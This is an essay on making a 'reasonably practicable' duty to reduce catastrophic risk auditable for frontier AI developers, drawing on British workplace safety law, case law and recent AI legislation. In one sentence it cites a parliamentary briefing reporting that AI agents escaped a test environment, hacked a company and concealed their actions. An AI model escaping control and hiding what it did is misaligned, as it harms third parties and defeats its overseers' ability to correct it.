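# Making a "reasonably practicable" duty to reduce catastrophic risk auditable for frontier AI developers

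## The duty and why it is discussed for frontier AI

Under the general duties in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, Great Britain's main workplace safety statute, employers must protect people from the risks of their work "so far as is reasonably practicable" (often shortened to SFAIRP). The Act sets a result and lets employers choose how to achieve it. Some writers on AI policy want to apply the same approach to AI, including to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Such a duty would bind those companies only if outsiders could tell whether they had met it.

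Section 2 of the Act requires employers to ensure their employees' health, safety and welfare at work. It then lists particular matters: machinery and systems of work, the handling and storage of substances, training and supervision, the condition of the building, and the ways in and out of it. The qualifier "so far as is reasonably practicable" recurs in every item on the list. Employers with five or more employees must also write down their safety policy, revise it when necessary and bring it to their staff's attention.

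Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people other than its employees to risks to their health or safety. Because the duty concerns exposure to risk, an employer can breach it before anyone is hurt. Regulations can also require an employer to tell these people about aspects of its business that might affect their safety. Section 3 is the closer model for AI because a catastrophic AI failure would mostly harm people who do not work for the developer.

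### Hazard, risk and the wet staircase

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains its basic vocabulary in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff. One of the guide's examples, water on a staircase, can illustrate most of these terms.

Suppose rain leaks through an office roof onto the stairs. The company that runs the office is the dutyholder, meaning the legal duty falls on it. The water is a hazard, something that can cause harm. The risk combines the likelihood that someone slips with the severity of the injury. The company could mop the stairs, patch the roof, or replace the staircase with a lift. Mopping and patching are cheap and remove most of the risk, so the law requires them. It would probably not require the lift, because a dutyholder may refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Once the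 company has done everything the law requires, the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats ALARP and "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) as interchangeable except in formal legal documents.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a given person. A clerk who climbs the wet stairs ten times a day has a higher individual risk than a visitor who comes once a month. HSE puts a British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident at work below one in 100,000. Societal risk is the yearly chance of an accident that kills many people at once. The staircase carries almost no societal risk because each fall usually involves only one person.

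The difference between individual and societal risk matters a good deal for AI. In a town of 10,000 people where each person has a one in 100,000 chance of dying from some local activity in a given year, the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. If the deaths come in separate accidents, about one person dies each decade. If they could come only from a single explosion that kills everyone, the explosion would happen on average once in 100,000 years. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both cases, and only the societal risk differs. Catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable damage, looks much more like the explosion.

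### How Britain came to set goals

The 1974 Act replaced older laws that regulators call prescriptive because they tell the employer what to do and often how. By 1970 nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments covered British workplaces, but about five million workers fell outside all of them. In May of that year Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. Maurice Macmillan, by then employment secretary, presented its findings to the House of Commons on 19 July 1972 (Hansard, 1972).

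The Robens committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), opened by reporting that about 1,000 people were killed at work every year and half a million were injured. In factories, the yearly death rate had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the annual figures for the 1960s showed no clear trend, and the committee suspected that the old method had run into diminishing returns.

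Its main criticism was that there was too much law and that the law went out of date. Rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry, and a set from 1921 governed a lead-making process that nobody used any more. New regulations under the Factories Act had recently taken an average of five years to get from first draft to promulgation, and one had taken fifteen. Most accidents also did not involve a broken rule. When factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966, they counted 270 reportable accidents and could attribute only 50 to clear breaches of regulations.

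The committee proposed that Parliament enact a short statement of general duties, supported by fewer regulations and more codes of practice, which experts could revise quickly. Primary responsibility would lie with the people who create the risks and the people who work with them. This approach is called goal-setting law. For the wet staircase, a prescriptive rule might require a non-slip strip of a fixed width on every step, which an inspector can check with a ruler. A goal-setting duty also covers the roof and hazards that no one has thought to write a rule for, but it requires both the inspector and the company to exercise judgment.

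Many people disliked the idea. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), a history of the inquiry, recounts that the Trades Union Congress opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care and expected standards to suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. The Guardian said Robens had "too much faith in human nature". Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up the philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." Robens was also an awkward person to propose it, because he had run the Coal Board when one of its spoil tips collapsed onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, and the tribunal that investigated the disaster was highly critical of him.

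Some of the committee's own evidence supported detailed rules. After specific regulations on power presses came in during 1965, reported accidents at those machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, and the committee accepted this as strong evidence that such rules can work. It sensibly suggested choosing a regulation over a code when the rule-maker can describe the problem and the remedy precisely and both are likely to stay the same, as with power presses. It also pointed to a compromise in the asbestos regulations of 1969, which imposed a broad duty to protect workers from dangerous dust. The inspectorate published the numbers it would use to interpret that duty, and could change them without a new regulation.

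The structure has lasted. *Reclaiming health and safety for all* (2011), an independent review for the UK government by the risk scholar Ragnar Löfstedt, found no general case for radically changing it.

### What a frontier AI developer does, and what could go wrong

A frontier AI developer trains a model on very large amounts of data, tests it, adds safeguards, and then sells access to it or releases it for others to run. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples. According to the paper, California's statute covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations.

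Three catastrophic risks are at issue. Two come from misuse, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a large-scale cyber attack. The third is loss of human control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes an incident in summer 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. Rough also notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

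The 1974 Act already applies to some uses of AI. According to HSE's statement of its regulatory approach to AI (2025), the Act applies whatever technology an employer uses, and employers must assess AI that affects health and safety at work as they would any other source of risk. HSE's list of its roles covers workplaces and work equipment but does not mention vetting general-purpose models before release. Britain has no statute aimed at frontier developers. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states that had enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks by August 2026.

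### The case for borrowing the duty

Robens objected to regulations that took five years to write. The objection has more force in an industry that replaces its leading products within months. By the committee's test, most AI safeguards are poor candidates for detailed rules, because both the problems and the remedies keep changing. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues reach a similar position on AI regulation in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They recommend that governments start mainly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build regulatory expertise, and move towards specific rules over time. They concede that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce.

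An outsider can do very little to test whether a company follows a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A SFAIRP duty is easier to test because the outsider can ask what each safeguard the company left out would have cost and how much risk it would have removed.

The other argument for borrowing is that the developer knows most about the risk. According to HSE, British safety law rests mainly on the idea that whoever creates a risk is in the best position to control it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, says in a model bill on product liability that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. The charity Carnegie UK, in a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into AI governance, recommends the 1974 Act as a working example of a duty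 of care enforced by a regulator, and says such models are worth exploring before untested ones. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues more broadly that the AI industry could learn from risk management in older safety-critical industries.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their models are safe, gives a more technical reason for using ALARP. Risk assessment usually combines probability with severity. If an assessor treats human extinction as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability gives an unbounded risk, and the calculation is useless. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem because a company may go ahead once the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained. But if the harm is infinite, so is the value of any reduction in its probability, and no finite cost would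 be grossly disproportionate. Someone still has to put a finite figure, or at least a rough bound, on the harm.

### The first doubt, and what "auditable" means

Developers may end up deciding for themselves what "reasonably practicable" means, because the knowledge that makes them the right party to choose safeguards also makes their choices hard to challenge. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to innovate on safety, but that their incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The Robens committee could trust industry more because Britain already had what the committee considered probably the most thorough system of official supervision in the world, whereas no AI regulator has comparable experience.

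Evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that the duty remains vague even to specialists, half a century after the Act. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), written with input from nuclear operators and their regulators, reports that companies can find ALARP hard to determine and to evidence, that views of what is "reasonable" differ, and that people struggle to decide when "enough evidence is enough". It also reports that this uncertainty sometimes pushes operators into excessive caution and extra paperwork, whereas a sceptic would expect AI companies to use it to justify doing too little. A likely explanation is that nuclear regulators can hold up a project until they are satisfied. Frontier AI developers still have the final say on most decisions about their models, so vagueness would tend to favour them.

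A duty is auditable when a competent outsider with access to the records can reach a reasoned verdict on whether the dutyholder has met it, and a second such outsider would probably agree. The duty is easy to audit for the office staircase. An auditor can read the cleaning log and the accident book, look at the roof, and ask for the builder's quote that the company turned down. Another auditor with the same file would very likely agree. For an AI model, the file might contain test results for dangerous abilities, the safeguards the company considered, their costs, and its reasons for rejecting some of them. A developer can be required to keep such a file, but it is harder to get auditors to agree, because two competent people can read the same test results and still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

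An audit can establish whether a company met its legal duty, but meeting that duty does not guarantee safety. HSE tells its staff that harm can still occur when a risk is ALARP.

British institutions have spent decades reducing disagreement about what is "reasonably practicable". Courts have interpreted the phrase and settled who must prove what was reasonably practicable. Regulators have published upper and lower limits on tolerable risk, and they recognise established good practice as the normal minimum, which settles the great majority of cases. Where good practice doesn't cover a case, there are conventions for weighing cost against risk, including a sum of money for each death prevented. Operators in some high-hazard industries must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the regulator's specialists examine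 it. The whole system relies on the records that companies keep and on inspectors with the power to prosecute.

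## What AI laws and bills now require of developers

As of early December 2026, no AI law in force requires a developer to keep reducing catastrophic risk until further reduction would be unreasonable. The American state laws mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The European Union's AI Act comes closer because it requires developers to mitigate risk, but it doesn't specify how far they must reduce it. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has proposed a duty to prevent harm, and the 1974 Act may already cover some of what developers do there.

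### Three kinds of obligation

Suppose a developer's model has a filter that blocks most requests for help with biological weapons, and adding a second filter would cost $3 million a year. Everyone agrees the second filter would prevent $2 million of expected harm a year, although in practice nobody could state that figure with much confidence.

A framework duty requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and controls risk. The developer must install the second filter only if it promised to in its framework. An auditor can compare the framework with what the developer did.

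A duty of reasonable care requires the developer to do what a sensible company in its position would do. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule of thumb that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Under that rule, the developer may leave out the second filter, because it costs $3 million and would prevent $2 million in expected harm. A court might also look at what competing developers do.

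A risk-reduction duty such as SFAIRP requires more. A cost of $3 million is not grossly out of proportion to $2 million of harm, so the developer would probably have to install the filter, even if its framework never mentioned one. The auditor therefore needs estimates of the harm and the cost, and a view on how large a gap between them counts as gross.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets its capability thresholds (levels of model ability at which it commits to added safeguards), what mitigations it applies, how it secures its model weights and how it manages risk from models it uses internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as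 a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, a company's promises become legal duties, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law only lists topics the framework must cover and sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer can limit its duties by promising little. It can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An auditor applying SB 53 could catch a developer that promised the second filter and never installed it, but not one that priced the filter, rejected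 it and left it out of the framework.

New York came closer to imposing a substantive duty. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

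California's legislature had passed a similar standard in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators in both states passed a standard that would have let a court judge the safeguards themselves, but neither governor accepted it.

Illinois enacted the third state law on developers' safety frameworks, SB 315.

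### The European Union's duty to mitigate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", test the model by simulating attacks on it, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it also includes serious effects on fundamental rights and on the European market.

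A duty to mitigate applies to the risk itself, regardless of what the company has promised. Taken literally, it doesn't define how much mitigation is enough. A developer with one weak filter has mitigated the risk a little, and a developer with ten good ones could still mitigate it further. Article 56 comes closest to setting a limit, since it provides for codes of practice whose measures are "proportionate to the risks". Read naturally, that is a weaker test than SFAIRP. A developer could argue that spending $3 million on a filter to prevent $2 million of harm is disproportionate, whereas under SFAIRP it would have to show gross disproportion.

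The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must write a framework, decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and hold back any model whose risk exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

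Like Lord Robens's model for British workplace safety law, the EU arrangement puts a code beneath a short general duty, but the EU Code settles less. A British code for machinery can specify the guard, whereas the EU Code mostly specifies a process and lets the developer choose the risk level that the process enforces. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026, so there is little practice to show how strictly it will interpret "mitigate".

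### Proposals in the United States Congress

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Of the proposals, this one has the name closest to the British duty. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. By 14 September 2026 the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed over who would run the safety tests.

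Depending on that text, a duty to design "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe could concern the developer's intentions and procedures. A company might then satisfy it by showing that it had a serious design process, even if it had rejected a cheap and effective safeguard. A British court would consider the rejected safeguard. If the senators want that result, the bill has to state how much a developer must do, which the reported terms do not.

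Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House on 23 July 2026. Depending on a developer's size, the bill would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

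By 4 December, three stronger proposals had been made, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers.

- Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would set no binding federal safety standards.
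- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before it released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

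MONITOR is the most promising of these for borrowing the British method, although licensing is a different legal tool from a general duty. Like nuclear operators in Britain, a developer that needs permission has a strong reason to explain its safeguards properly. A licensing regulator could ask the developer to list the measures it rejected and justify each rejection. But the regulator could also approve models on much weaker evidence, depending on the approval standard that Congress and the regulator choose.

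### Anthropic's draft and the cost of stopping a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had circulated its own draft bill, and *Politico* published it on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would first have to petition a federal court with a detailed case against the model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

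Anthropic's draft also requires the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that it does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it would be the main subject of the petition. Still, the draft differs sharply from SFAIRP, which tilts the comparison towards safety. The draft lists only the harm from blocking the model, and it requires the government to prove its case about a model that the developer understands better than anyone else does.

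The audit provisions have a related weakness, in that the outside evaluators who assess developers' models and practices could certify themselves as qualified. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The test of auditability set out earlier was whether two auditors would agree, and without a standard they would have no common basis for doing so. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the original FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

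Both Anthropic's draft and the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic had promised changes after the leak. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

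### What Britain has proposed

Two parliamentary committees called for new duties on AI developers in the autumn of 2026. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September, asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, and argued that the duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. This is close to HSE's principle that the people who create a risk should control it. The committee also wants due diligence obligations for developers as well as deployers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). However, its main concern is discrimination, privacy and remedies for individuals rather than mass death.

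The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) deals directly with frontier AI. It recommends combining "a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm" with targeted rules for known risks, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international agreement.

The summary does not qualify the duty with "reasonably practicable" or any other limit. An unqualified duty would be far stricter than the 1974 Act. If a fraudster used a model to write a convincing letter, the developer would have failed to prevent harm, however careful it had been and however little the model had contributed. Parliament would almost certainly add some limit, such as SFAIRP or reasonable care. That choice would determine whether the developer in the earlier example had to buy its second filter.

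The Committee also identifies ten gaps in the British framework, the first being that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Rough quotes the government's description of AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms", which leaves open how much prevention is enough. The Committee believes that government, answerable to Parliament, must decide what risks society should accept. SFAIRP can operate without a fixed threshold because it compares each safeguard with its cost. But a company could then do everything reasonably practicable and still run a risk that the public would never accept, so a duty of this kind would also need an upper limit on risk.

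Several of the other gaps concern what an auditor could see or do. Britain has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. On 12 October, the AI minister told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that the government had been working with the companies and Washington to "retain access" to models before release.

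### The government's position

Ministers have neither promised nor ruled out a frontier AI bill. In a letter to the business committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the minister was less keen at the Labour Party conference, declining to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan also argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, called this an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but can avoid this by obtaining licences.

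The October statement did raise one narrower option. Narayan was considering whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against AI-enabled cyber attacks and loss of control, for example through reporting of near misses. The bill concerns essential services such as health, energy and water. Near-miss reports would give an auditor useful evidence, but a duty on hospitals and water companies would not make a developer justify its safeguards.

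The closest thing to a reply to *Guardrails for growth* came on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee of senior MPs. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that the principles echoed many of the committee's own.

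None of the four is a duty to reduce risk. The third comes closest, since experts would check whether developers manage risks "effectively", but they would need to know how effective that management must be. In the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the government promises that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It also commits to passing the cyber bill, but the announcement includes no bill for frontier developers.

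### Could the 1974 Act already reach a developer?

On its face, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act is broad enough to cover AI developers. It applies to how every employer conducts its "undertaking", meaning its business, and the wording does not confine it to factories or physical equipment. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. If a police operation can be an undertaking that exposes the public to risk, then in principle a London company's training and release of an AI model can be one too.

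The Act protects only health and safety, however, so it would not cover a cyber attack that destroyed $1 billion of data but injured nobody. If a terrorist misused a model, the developer would argue that the terrorist created the risk and the model only contributed. The case would be clearer if the developer's own AI agents escaped, because the danger would come directly from the company's activity. No British prosecutor appears to have brought either kind of case against an AI developer.

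The Act's geographic reach may be the larger obstacle, because with limited exceptions it applies only to activities in Great Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond British jurisdiction. If such a firm trained its model in Texas, decided in San Francisco to release it, and employed a research team in London, Section 3 would clearly cover risks from the London team's experiments. It would be much harder to treat the release as part of the London undertaking, even if the model harmed people in Manchester.

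Section 6 deals with products and usefully covers importers and suppliers as well as designers and manufacturers. Anyone who supplies an article for use at work must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it is safe to use there. The supplier must also arrange any necessary testing and provide adequate information about safe use. Designers and manufacturers must carry out research to discover risks and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. Much of this seems a reasonable description of what a frontier developer ought to do before a release.

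The Act defines an article for use at work as plant designed for people to use or operate at work, or a component of such plant. Plant includes machinery, equipment and appliances. Software that controls a robot arm might count as a component, but a general-purpose model that an office worker reaches through a web browser fits the definition much less well. Even if a court accepted that such a model was an article, section 6 concerns safety during use at work, so it would not cover a private individual who asks the model for help with a pathogen. A supplier can also shift part of its duty to the buyer if the buyer undertakes in writing to take specified safety steps. This would let developers pass down responsibility in some of the ways that the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised.

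In its 2025 statement on AI, described earlier, HSE does not claim this wider remit. In a prosecution under section 3, a regulator with no stated role in vetting frontier models would therefore have to prove that a model had exposed the public to risk. Parliament could remove most of the doubt with a short amendment that named AI developers as dutyholders, covered models supplied from abroad and gave a competent regulator access to the models.

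## How courts decide what is reasonably practicable

If Parliament placed a duty on AI developers in the words of the 1974 Act, courts would interpret it using more than seventy-five years of case law, mostly about mines, factories and building sites. The cases are fairly clear about who must prove what and when a company must weigh up a precaution, but less clear about how far the cost of the precaution must exceed the risk before the company may refuse it.

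### The two scales in Edwards

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. According to CASCAIDr's summary, a hidden defect in the rock caused the side of an underground roadway to fall on a colliery timberman, killing him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The Coal Board could escape liability only by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable.

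Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner had to make a computation, weighing the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice that the precaution involved, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner who could show a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, was excused. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

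The Coal Board lost because it had never weighed the risk against the burden of averting it. It had already put artificial supports in more than half of its roads, but its officials had not considered whether to support this one. Exall, in *Reasonable practicability*, a guide for lawyers, draws out the rule that the owner must make this computation before the accident.

That rule is useful to an auditor because it calls for a dated record. The developer in the earlier example could spend $3 million a year on a second filter against biological weapons requests. An auditor can ask for the assessment of that filter and check whether the developer wrote it before releasing the model. A developer with no assessment would be in much the same position as the Coal Board.

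### Does the disproportion have to be gross?

Five years later the House of Lords decided *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954). A miner had died in a roof fall caused by "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect in advance. The owner could have propped every roof in the mine, but the judges held that it did not have to.

Lord Reid said that a company must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He noted that the danger was very rare and that propping would have been expensive, though not prohibitively so. Props would not have come close to protecting the miners completely and might have given them a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that a court could measure the duty solely by comparing the risk with the money, time or trouble involved, and neither judge's formulation includes the word "gross".

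More than half a century later, in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), Lord Mance used *Marshall* to question the stricter test. A lower court had said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer may leave out a precaution. Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on the statute and noted that it rested on remarks in two cases older than *Marshall*. The same objection must apply to a requirement of gross disproportion, which is more demanding.

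There are good reasons not to treat this remark as the end of the gross disproportion test. Lord Mance had already decided the case on another ground, so the remark was not binding. Lord Dyson, who was also in the majority, expressly adopted the two preceding paragraphs of Lord Mance's judgment but not this one, and accepted that *Edwards* was the classic statement of the test. The case was also a civil claim under the Factories Act 1961 rather than a prosecution under the 1974 Act.

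Lawyers interpret the result differently. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* concluded that a disproportion is still required but "need not be gross". A speaker quoted in the safety magazine SHP thought that civil law requires proportionality and criminal law requires gross disproportion. HSE still tells its staff to use gross disproportion, which is the sensible working assumption for a regulator. But a developer told to spend $3 million to prevent $2 million of harm would have a respectable argument to make in court.

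Parliament could close off that argument by defining the phrase. Australia did so in section 18 of its model Work Health and Safety Act, a template that most Australian states and territories have enacted. The section tells the dutyholder to weigh all relevant matters, including:

- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
- how much harm could result
- what the dutyholder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
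- whether suitable ways of reducing it are available
- the cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The dutyholder considers cost only after assessing the risk and the available safeguards. This settles the argument about whether the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the risk, but it does not set a numerical threshold. It also gives an auditor five headings to look for in the developer's file.

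### Who has to prove what

In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of the offence. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, however, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the House of Lords decided what the prosecution must prove before the burden shifts to the employer. Shaun Riley, an employee, was fatally injured in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck (Horlock and Snarr, *Proving it in reverse*). The companies argued that prosecutors had to identify the particular acts or omissions that broke the law. The judges disagreed, holding that prosecutors need only prove that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury. The employer must then show that it could not reasonably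 have done more.

A case from the following year, *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), shows how little prosecutors can be required to prove at this first stage. EGS, a small company, had fitted the electrical parts of the entrance gates to a block of flats. A nine-year-old boy leaned through a gap beside the gates and pressed the exit button, and the opening gate crushed him. The trial judge stopped part of the case against EGS because he thought the risk had not been foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the company caused the accident. EGS had a case to answer because the gap was wide enough for a child to reach the button.

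The reversed burden is controversial because a jury can convict a company even if it is unsure whether the company could have done more. In *R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021), a nursing home company and one of its directors challenged the burden in the Court of Appeal after a resident died from burns in a scalding bath. They argued that reasonable practicability was part of the offence, so the prosecution should prove it. They added that HSE had ample powers to investigate, and that an individual could go to prison despite the jury's doubts. The court held that the House of Lords had already approved the reversed burden in *Chargot*.

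The judges also gave reasons for it, taken from a 2003 case, *R v Davies*. A company that chooses to enter a regulated business accepts the controls that come with it. It should also be able to prove its defence easily, because it knows the facts. In complicated cases, prosecutors might struggle if "the only relevant expertise was with the defendant". That last reason applies to frontier AI at least as strongly as to plant hire, Mr Davies's business.

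### When a company could not have seen the danger coming

A company can raise foreseeability in its defence by arguing that a danger was too unlikely to justify another precaution. The House of Lords accepted this in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990). A contractor's employee had died in a flash fire while cleaning a paint-spray booth, after the contractor's workers used a flammable solvent against instructions. Lord Goff said that a court must weigh the likelihood of the danger against the cost of eliminating it. Austin Rover did not have to guard against misuse that it had no reason to expect.

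In *R v HTM Ltd* (2006), HSE argued that employers should take reasonable steps even against unforeseeable risks, and lost. Two of the engineering firm's workers had died beside the A66 when their equipment touched an overhead electricity cable (Thomas, 2006, *HSE loses appeal in unforseeable risks case*). LCCSA's summary of the case explains that a company may bring evidence that it took all reasonable steps to eliminate the likelihood of the danger. The law firm CMS, in *R v HTM reasonable practicability examined*, recorded a concern that prosecutors would now have to set out what the employer should have done, which would in effect move the burden of proof back to them. *Chargot* largely removed that concern two years later.

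It is less clear whether foreseeability also affects what the prosecution must prove. In *EGS*, the Court of Appeal said that prosecutors had to prove only that a risk was more than trivial or fanciful, not that anyone could have foreseen it. Two years later, *Baker* cast doubt on this.

Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory with noise of about 85 to 86 decibels, and she lost a little of her hearing. A government code of 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels but warned that staying below it would not remove all risk. The lower appeal court held that the workplace was unsafe because it damaged her hearing, whatever people thought at the time. The UK Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two. Lord Mance wrote that there is "no such thing as an unchanging concept of safety". Courts must judge a workplace by the knowledge and standards of its time, and in the 1970s and most of the 1980s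 an average employer could rely on the code.

Lord Kerr, who dissented, pointed out that the code contained a warning to employers about lower noise levels. By 1976 employers could also use a British Standard to estimate how many workers the noise would harm. He thought a prudent employer would have acted on those warnings.

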